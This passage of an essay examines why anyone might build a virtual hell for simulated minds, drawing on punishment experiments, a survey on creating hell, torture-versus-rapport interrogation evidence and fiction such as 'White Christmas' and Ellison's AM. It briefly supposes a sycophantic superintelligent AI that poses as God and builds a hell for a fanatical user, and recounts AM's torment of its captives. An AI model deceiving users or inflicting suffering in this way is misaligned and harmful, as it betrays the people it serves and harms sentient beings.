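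Speed also makes mistakes much harder to correct. A man wrongly sentenced to 20 years may go free after five because a witness comes forward, which spares him the other 15. O'Brien had served his whole sentence within hours, before anyone had much chance to reopen his case. If the police discovered that they had copied the wrong man and took ten minutes to stop the simulation, the copy would live through another 10,000 years in that time.

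A retributivist would also have trouble deciding how much punishment a simulated year amounts to. If O'Brien had spent 20 years in an ordinary prison, he would have missed his daughter's childhood and much of his working life. He misses neither, so his sentence is in one way lighter. But he keeps the memories after his release. If the machine wrote them directly into his brain, perhaps nobody lived through those 20 years, and his suffering began only when he woke up believing that he had. The Argrathi chose how many years he would remember, but they can't know how long or how badly he will suffer from the memories.

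### Do people punish for desert or deterrence?

Writers can give fictional officers any motive, but experiments offer some evidence about what real people want when they punish. Asking people directly doesn't work very well because most agree with every respectable reason they hear, so Carlsmith and colleagues inferred their participants' motives from the punishments they chose.

The method depends on deterrence and desert justifying different punishments. If the police catch half of all thieves, a £200 fine costs each thief £100 on average. If they catch only one in ten, the fine has to be £1,000 to have the same effect. Somebody who punishes to deter should therefore be harsher on crimes that are hard to detect, and should also be harsher on those that will get a lot of publicity. Somebody who punishes for desert should ignore both factors and consider the harm and the offender's reasons.

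In their first study, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and recommended a punishment. Some read about an embezzler and others about a man who illegally dumped toxic waste for profit. Depending on the version, the embezzler either passed the money to his company's underpaid workers overseas or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts. The researchers also varied how easy the crime was to detect or how much publicity it would get. On a seven-point scale of severity, the average punishment was 4.1 for the less blameworthy crimes and 5.4 for the more blameworthy ones. Detection and publicity made no significant difference.

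In the second study, with 329 students, the researchers made the contrasts stronger and confirmed that participants noticed them, but again only blameworthiness affected the sentences, which rose from three or four weeks in jail to about a year. The researchers then asked 96 of the students to sentence the offender again, once according to desert and once according to deterrence. The desert sentences averaged 3.7, almost the same as the 3.8 these students had given unprompted, while the deterrence sentences averaged 4.8. When told to deter, the students punished more, even if the crime was easy to detect.

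In the third study, 351 students could also rate how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and into preventing similar crimes. They gave prevention 5.5 out of 7 and catching the embezzler 4.2. When asked directly, they supported both deterrence and desert, and rated desert slightly higher. The sentences they chose still depended on how blameworthy the embezzler was, and how hard he was to detect had no effect.

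These were students at an elite university judging imaginary business crimes, and they might react differently to a murderer like Joe. But some other research supports the same conclusion. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000), which reports an earlier pair of experiments, found that sentences rose with the seriousness of an offence but did not change with the risk that the offender would repeat it. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) used nationally representative samples and found that people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences. Carlsmith and colleagues also review research on capital punishment. Supporters often said that executions deter crime, but strong evidence to the contrary did not change their attitude to the death penalty, which suggests that they had another reason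 for supporting it, like the warden who turns down the painless edit.

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, tested the retributive motive more directly. They let people pay to punish someone who had broken a social norm but would never learn of the punishment. Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid, even though the punishment could not teach the offender anything. This finding makes the secret punishment of Joe's copy more believable as human behaviour.

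The reason people react this way is less certain. A popular explanation is that retribution is a quick intuition that careful thought only occasionally overrides. *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model* argues that this explanation has little concrete evidence behind it. If it is wrong, giving a court more time to think won't necessarily make the court less retributive.

A court might punish copies because the public wants it to, not only to prevent private revenge. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's *Putting Desert in Its Place* describes a theory, developed by Robinson and his co-authors, that people obey the law more readily when its punishments match what they think offenders deserve. A court that punished for this reason could also accept the engineer's fake footage.

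Satisfying the public would not require anywhere near 1.44 million years. Participants in these experiments gave lighter sentences for smaller crimes and better motives, which suggests they thought a punishment could be too severe. Someone who reasoned as they did and believed Joe's copy was guilty would have a reason to switch it off after a couple of seconds. Carlsmith and colleagues gave their students no option harsher than life imprisonment, so their results don't show how many people would choose to leave the copy running, which is closer to what a survey about creating a hell would have to ask.

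## How many people say they would create a hell?

David Althaus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia for their Effective Altruism Forum essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Depending on the country, 11% to 25% of the respondents whose answers they kept agreed that people should create a hell if there isn't one, and gave consistent answers to two other questions.

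### What the respondents said

Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell didn't exist, or stopped existing, people should create it so that all evil people suffer extremely forever. Another was that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The last was that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

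People can agree with a sentence without much thought, so the researchers counted only those who also gave two matching answers elsewhere. When asked how long the most evil people should be in unbearable pain, these respondents chose "forever", the last of 11 options that started at "not at all" and included millions of years. They also indicated on a slider that at least 1% of the world's population, or more than 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. The table shows how many people met all three conditions.

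| Statement | United States, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---:|---:|
| People should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Many people who didn't meet the standard still thought that some people deserve unbearable pain forever. Among all respondents, more than half put the share at 1% or more, and a quarter put it at 7% or more.

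People don't need a religion to say they would create a hell. Most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics, yet China was among the three countries with the highest rates.

### How far to trust the answers

The researchers excluded about 65% of the people they surveyed. They kept only those who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and gave a plausible age. They also excluded anyone whose answers for the share of humanity that deserves an extremely happy life and the share that deserves eternal pain added up to more than 110%. Nobody can deserve both, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%, but the researchers left some room for bad arithmetic.

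The result apparently doesn't depend on excluding so many people. Clare Harris, the co-author who analysed the data, told readers that the strict figures held up when she included everyone who had failed the attention checks. The team also looked at a smaller sample of 748 people who were fluent in the survey's language, made no arithmetic errors and wrote thoughtful comments. Their answers were similar, though somewhat less retributive.

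Random clicking can't explain the result either. Someone who clicked at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven, choose "forever" once in 11, and almost always put the slider at 1% or more. The chance of all three is about 4%, so random answers would pull the figures in the table down. Someone who always picked the option on the far right could push them up, because he would agree strongly and choose "forever". But if he also dragged both sliders to the end, his total would be 200%, and the researchers would drop him.

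More seriously, many people contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% both agreed and chose "forever" as the punishment for the worst people in the world. About half of those who wanted an eternal hell therefore chose a shorter punishment or none. Only 10.5% gave all three answers. Althaus and colleagues consider this their least reliable sample, since just 13% of it remained after exclusions. If the six national samples were about the same size, that left fewer than 70 Pakistanis, about seven of whom gave all three answers.

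The differences between countries are weak evidence about national character. Professional translators worked on the survey, but a phrase like "evil people" may still be stronger in one language than in another. The researchers also recruited their main British and American samples through Prolific and the other four through Positly, and the two services reach different people even within one country. Among Americans, 39% of those on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, against about 14% of those on Positly, which is much closer to the national figure. Some of the gap between China and Britain may therefore be due to the use of different recruitment services.

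The answers are also hard to interpret. Althaus and colleagues suspect that some respondents rushed to earn more per hour and read the statement about hell as asking whether they disliked evil people. The slider may have distorted other answers. If it moved in whole percentages, someone with only a few hundred tyrants in mind had to choose between nobody and 80 million people.

The researchers also suggest that some people may have wanted hell as a deterrent. They should be satisfied with an empty hell that everybody believed in, like the warden who accepts the fake footage, but the survey didn't offer that option. The question about who deserves eternal pain helps a little, because it shows that the respondent thinks about what people deserve, but it doesn't show that he would still want the pain if it deterred nobody.

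The survey also measured sadism and several attitudes that the researchers associate with fanaticism. Support for creating hell correlated with sadism at 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers deliberately chose a sadism scale with no items about people deserving to suffer, so shared wording doesn't explain the correlation. Correlations with the fanaticism items ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was for the statement that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree.

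These correlations are modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 6% for sadism and at most 14% for any of the fanaticism items. Most of the difference between people who want a hell and people who don't must therefore have some other source. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which could by itself produce part of the correlation.

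### Fanatical retributivism

Althaus and colleagues use the term fanatical retributivism for a desire to punish without the usual limits. Most people want to punish a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want them to suffer extremely or permanently. This agrees with the experiments on punishment, in which participants gave lighter sentences for lesser crimes. Althaus and colleagues define a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain of his beliefs, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. He may think that much of humanity deserves punishment and that no punishment is too severe.

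Althaus had already described this danger in a shorter post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. He pointed out that a fanatic's "wrongdoers" may include everyone who rejects his ideology, which for most ideologies means most people. He also argued that fanatics are unlikely to abandon such views through reflection, because their ideologies treat doubt as evil. The survey doesn't show whether its respondents are fanatics of this kind. One reader of the later essay suggested having a chatbot talk to the people who wanted a hell and nudge them towards mercy, to see how firmly they held their views. This would be useful because people who change their minds after a ten-minute conversation are unlikely to build a hell.

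Althaus and colleagues cite historical evidence from the Nazi concentration camps, Stalin's Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng. They accept that these regimes tortured people partly to deter others, extract information and control the population. But they think the suffering often went well beyond what those purposes required, and infer that retribution also played a part. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, since guards may also inflict more suffering than a regime needs because they enjoy cruelty or because nobody stops them.

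Some readers of the essay doubted that ideology matters so much. One argued that the Mongols committed enormous atrocities without thinking their enemies evil, and that the real danger is a large imbalance of power. A co-author replied that a pure conqueror would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever. This seems right about hells, because a conqueror wants land or obedience, and once he has them, he has at most a practical use for the suffering of the conquered. But the objection still matters, because even a fanatic would need overwhelming power to build a lasting hell.

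### From an opinion to a working hell

A person can sincerely want someone to suffer forever and still refuse to make it happen. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* (2017) with a fantasy in which Hitler is paralysed, blind and deaf, with a cancer that makes every moment feel like an infinity in hell. Sapolsky insists that he would never want to act on it, but he might well have chosen "forever" in a survey if he had been thinking about Hitler at the time.

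Althaus and colleagues think that advanced AI could narrow the gap between people saying they would create a hell and actually creating one. They write that the crew that bombed Hiroshima probably could not have killed the city's civilians by hand, but could bear to drop a bomb. With a powerful enough AI system, carrying out a wish might take no more effort than answering a survey. That would make it easier to create a hell, but people would also express their wishes as carelessly as they answer surveys. An obedient system would have to decide what to do for a Pakistani respondent who wants an eternal hell on one page of the survey and a shorter punishment on another.

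The essay describes three ways someone might come to build a hell. Two start from religion, which its authors consider the greater danger, although they say they know of no serious theologian who has advocated building one. Christianity and Islam both reserve judgement for God, so most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. Many also reject eternal torment. Christian universalists believe that God will eventually save everyone, annihilationists believe that the damned cease to exist, and the Sufi tradition in Islam stresses mercy. The danger therefore comes mainly from people who misread their religion, sometimes because they want an excuse for cruelty.

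A believer of this kind might try to make scripture come true. The Quran describes a fire in which the skin of the damned grows back so that they keep feeling the punishment. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed will see the sufferings of the damned perfectly and rejoice. The American theologian Samuel Hopkins, whom Althaus's earlier post quotes, thought that heaven would lose much of its happiness if the fire went out. Someone using technology to build the paradise in such texts might conclude that it needed a hell for the blessed to watch. Fanatics have tried to fulfil prophecies before. The jihadist group Islamic State wasted resources on the unimportant Syrian town of Dabiq because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle.

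Dabiq is not a very close precedent. A prophesied battle needs people to fight it, whereas believers usually think that God has already made hell or will make it himself. A fanatic, who is by definition absolutely certain, should see no need for a second one. This route is more plausible for a believer who has begun to doubt and wants his religion to be true anyway, or for one who thinks God acts through human hands. It also fits the societies in *Surface Detail* that built the hell of their own religion. In a footnote, Althaus and colleagues say that some of the novel's motives for building hells "aren't completely implausible".

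Another route is through a sycophantic AI system, one that tells its users what they want to hear. Existing chatbots do this to some extent. Althaus and colleagues imagine a superintelligent system that goes further and changes the world to match its user's beliefs. If the user were a religious fanatic, it might build the paradise in his scriptures and perhaps pose as God. The user would then expect to see the damned, so the system might create a hell without being asked.

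One weakness of this story is that a system willing to pose as God has no obvious reason to be honest about the damned. It could use unfeeling puppets, as the Pavulean authorities could have, and the user would be just as satisfied. Real victims would suffer only if the system had some other reason to want them, or if the easiest way to produce convincing screams also created minds that could feel pain.

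The remaining route is secular. A future regime might build a hell for "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries". This seems at least as plausible as the religious routes, because the regime would not have to justify taking over God's role. The officially secular regimes of the twentieth century ran enormous systems of torture, and the results from China suggest that support for eternal punishment doesn't depend on belief in God. But those regimes usually killed their enemies or worked them to death, and had no doctrine that required the suffering to last. They may also have had no means of keeping a prisoner in pain for ever.

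Liberal states might do the same. An Indonesian sociologist who commented on the essay pointed to the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in her country in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged in the name of fighting communism. One co-author agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but blamed fanatical anti-communism rather than liberalism. Even if he is right, people who consider themselves defenders of freedom can evidently come to see their enemies as a great evil to be destroyed by any means.

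How much harm these attitudes could do depends on who makes the decision. In a national vote, the people who met the strict standard would be outvoted everywhere. But a badly worded referendum might pass in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, where between 51% and 57% of respondents agreed with the bare statement about creating hell. The minority would matter far more if everyone could do as they liked with a share of the world's resources. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested in 2018 that humanity might divide the universe among its ten billion people, with perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. Under that arrangement, one person who really wanted a hell could build an enormous one without anyone else's agreement.

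Althaus and colleagues would therefore want any future constitution for space to forbid deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Such a law would be hard to enforce when the victims are uploaded minds, because the owner of a hell could claim that the prisoners in his computers felt nothing, as a sceptical Pavulean might.

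## Does torturing a copy produce reliable information?

An interrogator who torments an uploaded mind wants an answer, so his motive only makes sense if pain works and he can't get a reliable answer without it. Richard K. Morgan's novel *Altered Carbon* (2002) and "White Christmas" both include an interrogation inside a simulation, but the interrogators use very different methods.

### Two interrogations

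In Morgan's *Altered Carbon*, an implant records each person's mind, and people can move from one body to another. Takeshi Kovacs, a former soldier, is investigating the death of a rich man who has since been restored from a backup. Kovacs is using a body that belonged to a policeman named Ryker. According to SuperSummary's plot summary, an armed group seizes Kovacs, calls him Ryker and refuses to believe his cover story. They put him in a simulated woman's body, torture him to death, restart him and begin again.

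Kovacs's captors have mistaken him for somebody else, so he may not know some of what they want to find out. In the television version, according to IMDb, the torturer demands to know who he works for. In the novel, whatever the captors learn does them little good, because Kovacs gets out and kills several people at the clinic where they held him.

The police in "White Christmas" give Joe Potter's copy a companion instead. The copy believes it has a job at a remote outpost with a man called Matt Trent. According to the Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, Joe wakes on Christmas Day to find Matt cooking dinner. In five years they have never discussed why they took the job, and when Matt raises the subject, Joe wants him to answer first. Matt tells discreditable stories about his past, and Joe eventually tells him about the killing.

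Joe's copy doesn't know that anyone is interrogating it, so it has nothing to gain by inventing a crime. Kovacs, under torture, could hope to stop the pain by telling his captors whatever they wanted to hear, so Joe's confession is easier to believe than anything Kovacs might say. Matt's method is still cruel, because it depends on lying to the copy about where and what it is, and on years of isolation.

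### What a simulation changes for the interrogator

A simulation removes the physical limits on torture and also saves time. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, notes that a day outside can equal eight or nine months in Morgan's simulations. At that rate, a captive could go through about five years of torture in a week.

The captive's mind can still break. Kovacs's simulated body resets unharmed each time, but he keeps his memories. According to TV Tropes, the torturers in the television version treat their harshest program as a last resort because its only previous victim had a complete psychotic break. An interrogator could restore a broken mind from an earlier recording, but this would also erase any willingness to talk that the torture had produced.

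Resets are more useful for trying different approaches. If the captive gets angry when the interrogator mentions his family, the interrogator can start again with a copy that has no memory of the mistake. He can also use a detail that one copy let slip to convince the next that he already knows everything.

Torturing a copy is also easier to keep secret. The copied person may still be walking around, so nobody reports him missing, and the copy has no body to bruise. In "White Christmas", a copy can speak only to someone wearing a paired headset (Sci-fi Interfaces, *The Cookie*). *Mind Crimes* (2017), from the same site, argues that the police must know these copies are aware and have told themselves that "it's just code". It also argues that a company would be unlikely to keep such a secret across thousands of homes. A police force would have far fewer people to keep quiet, but secrecy would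 make its mistakes harder to catch, since nobody outside could point out that it had the wrong man.

A simulation can't speed up checking an answer. If a captive names a house, somebody has to go there and look. During an hour's journey, about ten days pass for a captive in Morgan's simulation. An interrogator could collect hundreds of answers overnight but need months to find out which were true.

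### Who names a location?

A captive who knows nothing will often say something to stop the pain. Suppose an interrogator looking for a hidden weapon holds 1,000 captives, 30% of whom know where it is. Under torture, 90% of those who know name the location, and 60% of those who don't know invent one.

Of the 300 who know, 270 name the location. Of the 700 who don't, 420 invent one. The interrogator now has 690 answers, and the chance that any one of them came from somebody who knows is

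270 / (270 + 420) ≈ 39%

Before the torture, a captive he picked at random had a 30% chance of knowing the location. Getting an answer raised that chance to only 39%. The answer is even less likely to be correct if some captives who know the location lie about it.

Reliability depends on how much more often copies that have the information answer than copies that don't. The table below keeps the 30% and changes the other two figures. All the figures are invented for illustration.

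| Method | Those who know and name a location | Those who don't know and invent one | Answers that come from someone who knows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Torture, as above | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Torture that nobody can resist | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Torture when those who know have trained to resist | 50% | 60% | 26% |
| Gentler questioning | 60% | 10% | 72% |

The second row is especially troubling for a virtual interrogator. Without the limits of a body, he can increase the pain until everybody talks, but then a captive's naming a place is no evidence that he knows the real one. The third row is worse, because a captive who names a location is less likely than average to know the real one. This could plausibly happen in Morgan's world, where Kovacs has had military training in surviving virtual torture and an innocent passer-by would have had none.

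Torture's one advantage in this example is that it produces 270 answers from people who know the location, against 180 for gentler questioning. An interrogator who could check every answer quickly and easily might accept 350 more false leads to get the extra 90. But he would do better to choose his captives more carefully. If 90% of them knew the location, 93% of the answers from torture would come from people who knew, even with the original success rates.

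The interrogator could also improve the odds by questioning two copies of each captive separately and trusting only matching answers. If the copies behave independently and ignorant copies choose at random among ten plausible places, both copies of a captive who knows the location will name it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Both copies of an ignorant captive will name the same place only 3.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1). About 91% of matching pairs would then come from captives who know the location.

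That is a large improvement, but copies of one mind are unlikely to be independent. If they start from the same recording and undergo the same torture, they may well invent the same place, and in the worst case the figure falls back to 39%. The interrogator could make the comparison more informative by varying the conditions. He could also compare answers from copies he had treated well, so the benefit of comparison is an argument for copying captives rather than for hurting them.

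### Why ask when you could read?

A society that can record and run a mind might be able to search its memories without questioning it. Neither story does much with this idea. In the television version of *Altered Carbon*, technicians plug into the implant that holds Kovacs's mind, yet the torturer still has to ask him questions. In the novel, according to SuperSummary, the police also question a suspect, Kadmin, in a virtual interrogation room, so poor equipment at the clinic doesn't fully explain the need for questions. The police in "White Christmas" have a complete copy of Joe's mind and still need Matt to befriend it.

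A writer could explain why interrogators question a copy instead of reading its memories by saying that running a mind is easier than understanding it. A technician could copy every connection in a brain and run the model without knowing which connections store the memory of a murder. One memory may be spread over many connections, and another brain may store a similar memory differently. Similarly, people can run a computer program without being able to read its code.

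This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't make torture necessary. An interrogator who can watch every simulated neuron could show a captive pictures of a thousand houses and look for signs that he recognised one. Investigators already try something similar with living suspects, by measuring sweating and other bodily responses to details only the culprit should know. The captive wouldn't need to cooperate or suffer, and an ignorant one couldn't make up a false answer. Torture would be useful only if the technology could copy a mind faithfully but couldn't detect recognition in it.

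The police in "White Christmas" may also question Joe because they want evidence for a court. A judge may understand a confession in Joe's own words better than a technician's interpretation of his neurons. A court that cared about accuracy would give little weight to a confession made under torture, so this reason also favours Matt's approach.

### The CIA's interrogations

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA secretly detained at least 119 people. It subjected 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included waterboarding, slamming detainees against walls and keeping them awake for up to 180 hours. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) concluded that these techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information or cooperation.

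Committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and found that seven of the 39 detainees had produced no intelligence while in custody. Several others made up information during or after the torture, including about the terrorist threats that worried the CIA most. Before 2001, the CIA itself had concluded from experience that coercion "will probably result in false answers".

The staff also examined 20 successes that the CIA had credited to the techniques. In some, nothing a detainee said during or after the torture was connected to the success. In the rest, the CIA already had the information from another source or had obtained it from the detainee before the torture started. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014) that the committee had found no case in which the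 techniques produced intelligence about an imminent attack, the situation many people thought justified them. But she also said the study did not find that detainees had never provided any intelligence.

Responding to an earlier version of the study, the CIA (2013) admitted that it had misdescribed one of the 20 successes several times and had made smaller errors in eight others. It defended the remaining 11 and maintained that its interrogations had produced unique intelligence that saved lives. It also objected that the committee had relied on documents without interviewing anyone involved. Feinstein said that a criminal investigation had made new interviews impractical and that her staff had used records of earlier ones. The committee's minority also rejected the study, and MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes its complaint that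 the authors were politically motivated.

The CIA conceded that it had never comprehensively studied whether the techniques worked, and that it had let the contractors who helped design them assess their effectiveness. Officers who saw the detainees arrive believed that gentler methods would not have worked in time, but the CIA accepted that such claims were speculative. It said that whether it could have obtained the same information without the techniques "is and will forever remain unknowable."

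The figure of seven out of 39 can't settle this either. The other 32 produced some intelligence, but the CIA usually started the techniques as soon as detainees arrived, so nobody knows what they would have said without torture. The seven who produced none may have resisted or known nothing useful. The record does undermine the CIA's claim that the torture was necessary, which it made to policymakers for years without good evidence.

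An interrogator with a recorded mind could answer the question that the CIA called unknowable. He could copy a captive, question one copy kindly and torture the other, and compare what they said. If he began with the kind interview and learned what he needed, he would have no reason to torture the other copy for information, and if he did so anyway, he would presumably want something else.

### False confessions and rapport

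People confess to things they haven't done even in ordinary police interrogations, which involve much less pressure than torture. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Medell Banks, an Alabama man whom police questioned for several days about a missing baby. He confessed that the child had been born alive and was buried near his home. Doctors later found that the supposed mother had been physically incapable of becoming pregnant, so the baby had never existed. About 12% of the more than 3,500 known wrongful convictions in the United States involved a false confession.

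Interrogators are also bad at recognising false confessions. In one study that Catlin and colleagues cite, prisoners recorded a true confession to their own crime and a false one to a crime they hadn't committed. Police officers were no better than students at telling which were true, but they were more confident. A confession can also make forensic examiners more likely to say that a fingerprint or DNA sample could match the suspect. Kovacs's captors might make the same mistake if they used his answers to interpret the other evidence.

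Catlin and colleagues combined 29 laboratory experiments in which researchers knew whether each participant was guilty. In a typical design, an actor invites participants to cheat on a task, and an interrogator then questions both those who cheated and those who didn't. Some interrogators used an accusatorial approach, in which they assumed guilt, rejected denials or exaggerated the evidence. Others used an information-gathering approach based on rapport and open questions.

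The odds of a false confession were 4.4 times as high with the accusatorial approach as with information-gathering. If 10% of innocent people confessed to an information-gathering interviewer, about 33% would confess to an accusatorial one. The accusatorial approach also produced fewer true confessions, though this difference could have been due to chance. In the hidden weapon example, this would mean that pressure mainly adds wrong answers.

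These results come mostly from American college students accused of minor misconduct, and the size of the effect varied a lot between experiments. None of the experiments involved torture. Torture might get more true answers than an accusatorial interview because the incentive to talk is much stronger, but innocent people would also have that incentive.

The experiments also raise some doubts about Matt's approach. His friendliness resembles information-gathering, but by sharing his own misdeeds he also makes Joe's crime seem less shameful, which is close to what researchers call minimization. The odds of a false confession were about four times as high with minimization as with information-gathering, although Catlin and colleagues advise caution about that part of their analysis. Joe's confession is true, but the same five years in a cabin might have persuaded an innocent copy that it had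 done something terrible.

Studies of real interrogations generally favour rapport, but the evidence is less clear. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a 5-Day Training on Science-Based Methods of Interrogation* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2024) studied training for American investigators. Science-based methods were associated with more cooperation and disclosure, while accusatorial methods were associated with less of both and more resistance from suspects. A related study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, evaluated real suspect interrogations before and after 43 investigators took such a course. The investigators used more of the recommended methods afterwards, and these methods were associated with more disclosure and more confessions.

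Neither result proves that the methods caused suspects to talk, since it is easier to build rapport with somebody who is already cooperative. Researchers also usually can't be sure which real suspects are guilty, so they can't tell how many of the extra confessions were true. Bettens, Cleary and Bull (2024), in *Humane Interrogation Strategies are Associated with Confessions, Cooperation, and Disclosure*, asked people in American prisons about their interrogations. Humane treatment was associated with disclosure, but neither rapport-building techniques by themselves nor confrontation predicted any of the outcomes. So treating a suspect decently may matter more than using any particular technique.

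### When would the torture stop?

Interrogation gives someone a reason to build a torture chamber, but not an eternal hell, because the captive may eventually tell everything he knows and most secrets lose their value. Once Joe's copy has confessed, the police have nothing left to ask it, so punishing it further needs a different motive.

A captive who knows nothing is in the worst position, because he can't prove that he knows nothing. If he says he doesn't know, his interrogator may take this for resistance. If he invents an answer, the interrogator will eventually find out and may conclude that he is hiding the real one. In a simulation, the interrogation can go on for centuries, so even an interrogator who only wants information could create something very like a hell for someone he has mistaken for an enemy.

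Interrogators may want more than information. In the television version of *Altered Carbon*, the man who tortures Kovacs is also avenging his brother's death, so he would probably have continued even if Kovacs had answered every question.

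## Who builds a virtual hell out of hatred or pleasure in cruelty?

Fictional tormentors include a computer that hates the people who built it, a programmer who copies colleagues he resents, and a deposed king who receives a toy kingdom. None of them wants information, obedient citizens or justice. Only the computer clearly needs its victims to be in pain, though most readers would call all three sadists.

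### AM, Daly and Excelsius

In Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the United States, Russia and China each build a giant computer called AM to manage the Third World War. The machines become conscious, merge and kill everyone except five people. AM has kept them alive in its underground caverns for 109 years. It starves them and has turned Benny, once a brilliant scientist, into something half ape. Ted, the narrator, realises that death is the only way out. He and another captive, Ellen, kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM can't bring the dead back, so it turns Ted into a soft, mouthless blob that can't kill itself.

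In the *Black Mirror* episode "USS Callister" (2017), Robert Daly is the chief technology officer of a company that makes an online game. His business partner, Walton, takes the credit for his work, and his staff laugh at him. Daly steals their DNA and uses it to create conscious copies of them in a private version of the game. There he is captain of a starship from his favourite television show, and the copies have to cheer for him and kiss him. The copy of a new employee, Nanette Cole, leads an escape.

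In Lem's *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, the robot inventor Trurl finds King Excelsius alone on an asteroid, where his rebellious subjects have exiled him. Excelsius demands his throne back. Trurl knows that restoring him would be terrible for his subjects, so he builds him a miniature kingdom in a box about three feet long, with towns, armies, traitors and one great poet. Excelsius uses its control knobs to declare martial law, a curfew and a special tax. A year in the box takes less than a minute outside, so its inhabitants live through more than 1,440 years of his rule for every day that passes outside.

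### Revenge, control and pain

A person who wants revenge wants somebody in particular to suffer for a wrong. Someone who wants control causes pain when it helps him get obedience. Someone who enjoys other people's pain will hurt even those who have never wronged him and already obey him. One person can have all three motives, but they lead to different choices of victim and different reasons to stop.

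Excelsius starts out wanting revenge. When he imagines returning to power, his iron fingers clutch the air as if they were closing around his subjects' throats. Yet he accepts a substitute kingdom whose people have never done anything to him. He beheads some of them and rewards others to spur them to what Lem calls "perfect fealty and worship of the throne". He also repeals some of his own decrees, and the people cheer him. He seems to want worship, which he is used to getting through cruelty. Nothing in Lem's story suggests that he gives his people hope only so that they can lose it, as the demon in the Pavulean Hell did with Chay.

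Revenge explains why Daly copied Walton, but not why he threw a copy of Walton's young son out of an airlock. According to Liptak's *Trapped in the machine*, Daly keeps the boy's DNA as leverage to make Walton cooperate. Revenge also doesn't explain much about how Daly treats Nanette, who admired him until a colleague warned her about him. When her copy refuses to play along, he removes her face so that she can't breathe. He restores it once she gives in, which he would have had no reason to do if he mainly wanted her to suffer.

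Control doesn't explain everything Daly does either. He uses Walton's copy as a footrest long after it has stopped resisting, which suggests he enjoys humiliating it. He could also have filled the ship with ordinary game characters, which would have obeyed him without torture, so he apparently wants submission from people who would rather refuse.

This assumes that Daly knows his crew can feel, and viewers disagree about that. In Reactor's *Black Mirror Uses Star Trek Tropes to Critique Male Nerd Fantasies* (2018), Natalie Zutter calls the copies sentient prisoners, but one reader suggested that Daly may see them as mere simulations, arguing that he would otherwise be as intimidated by them as he is by his colleagues. Another replied that Daly behaves differently at the office because he isn't all-powerful there. The second reader is probably right, since plenty of people who are timid at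 work bully those who can't fight back. Still, Daly's threats against the boy don't prove that he believes Walton's copy has feelings, because he would only need to expect it to react as Walton would.

The 2025 sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity", reveals another digital Daly at the centre of the main game. He insists he is a good guy while trying to copy Nanette against her will to keep him company. Liptak sees the same sadistic tendencies in him. But this Daly is lonely, and he would presumably prefer a companion who was happy to stay.

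AM has a grievance too. Ted explains that people gave it a mind but nothing to do with it, so that it "could merely be". Ted isn't a very reliable witness, because he insists that AM never tampered with his mind while claiming that the other four are plotting against him. But AM confirms its hatred in a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*. It says that engraving "hate" on every tiny part of its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits would not express a billionth of what it feels.

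Even so, revenge does not fully explain what AM does. As LitCharts' *Humanity vs Technology* points out, it is unclear why AM chose these five people, and AM is punishing them for what humanity as a whole did. Vengefulness can be useful because people are less likely to wrong someone who is certain to retaliate, but AM has killed everyone it could have deterred.

Ower argues in *Manacle-Forged Minds* that AM's contempt for its captives conceals envy. AM can't love, grow or die, so it degrades their sex lives, sends them disgusting food and is furious when four of them manage to die. He adds that AM shows self-hatred when it amputates its own circuits, and that Ted ends up resembling AM, since each is a mind with no way to express itself. Ower's Freudian account of AM's sexuality is less convincing, but envy explains the choice of torments better than revenge alone.

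If Ower is right, a life of its own might make AM lose interest in the five. Nobody in the story can offer it one, so the idea remains untested. AM's actions so far suggest that it wants suffering. Killing nearly everybody was already an enormous revenge, but AM spared five people so that it could torment them.

### Deserved suffering and spite

In everyday speech and most psychological research, a sadist is someone who enjoys other people's pain. Jim Buhler's *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2024) defines sadism more broadly, as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering", at least in some circumstances. Someone who wants criminals to suffer only because they deserve it is a sadist in this sense, even if he finds the punishment unpleasant to watch.

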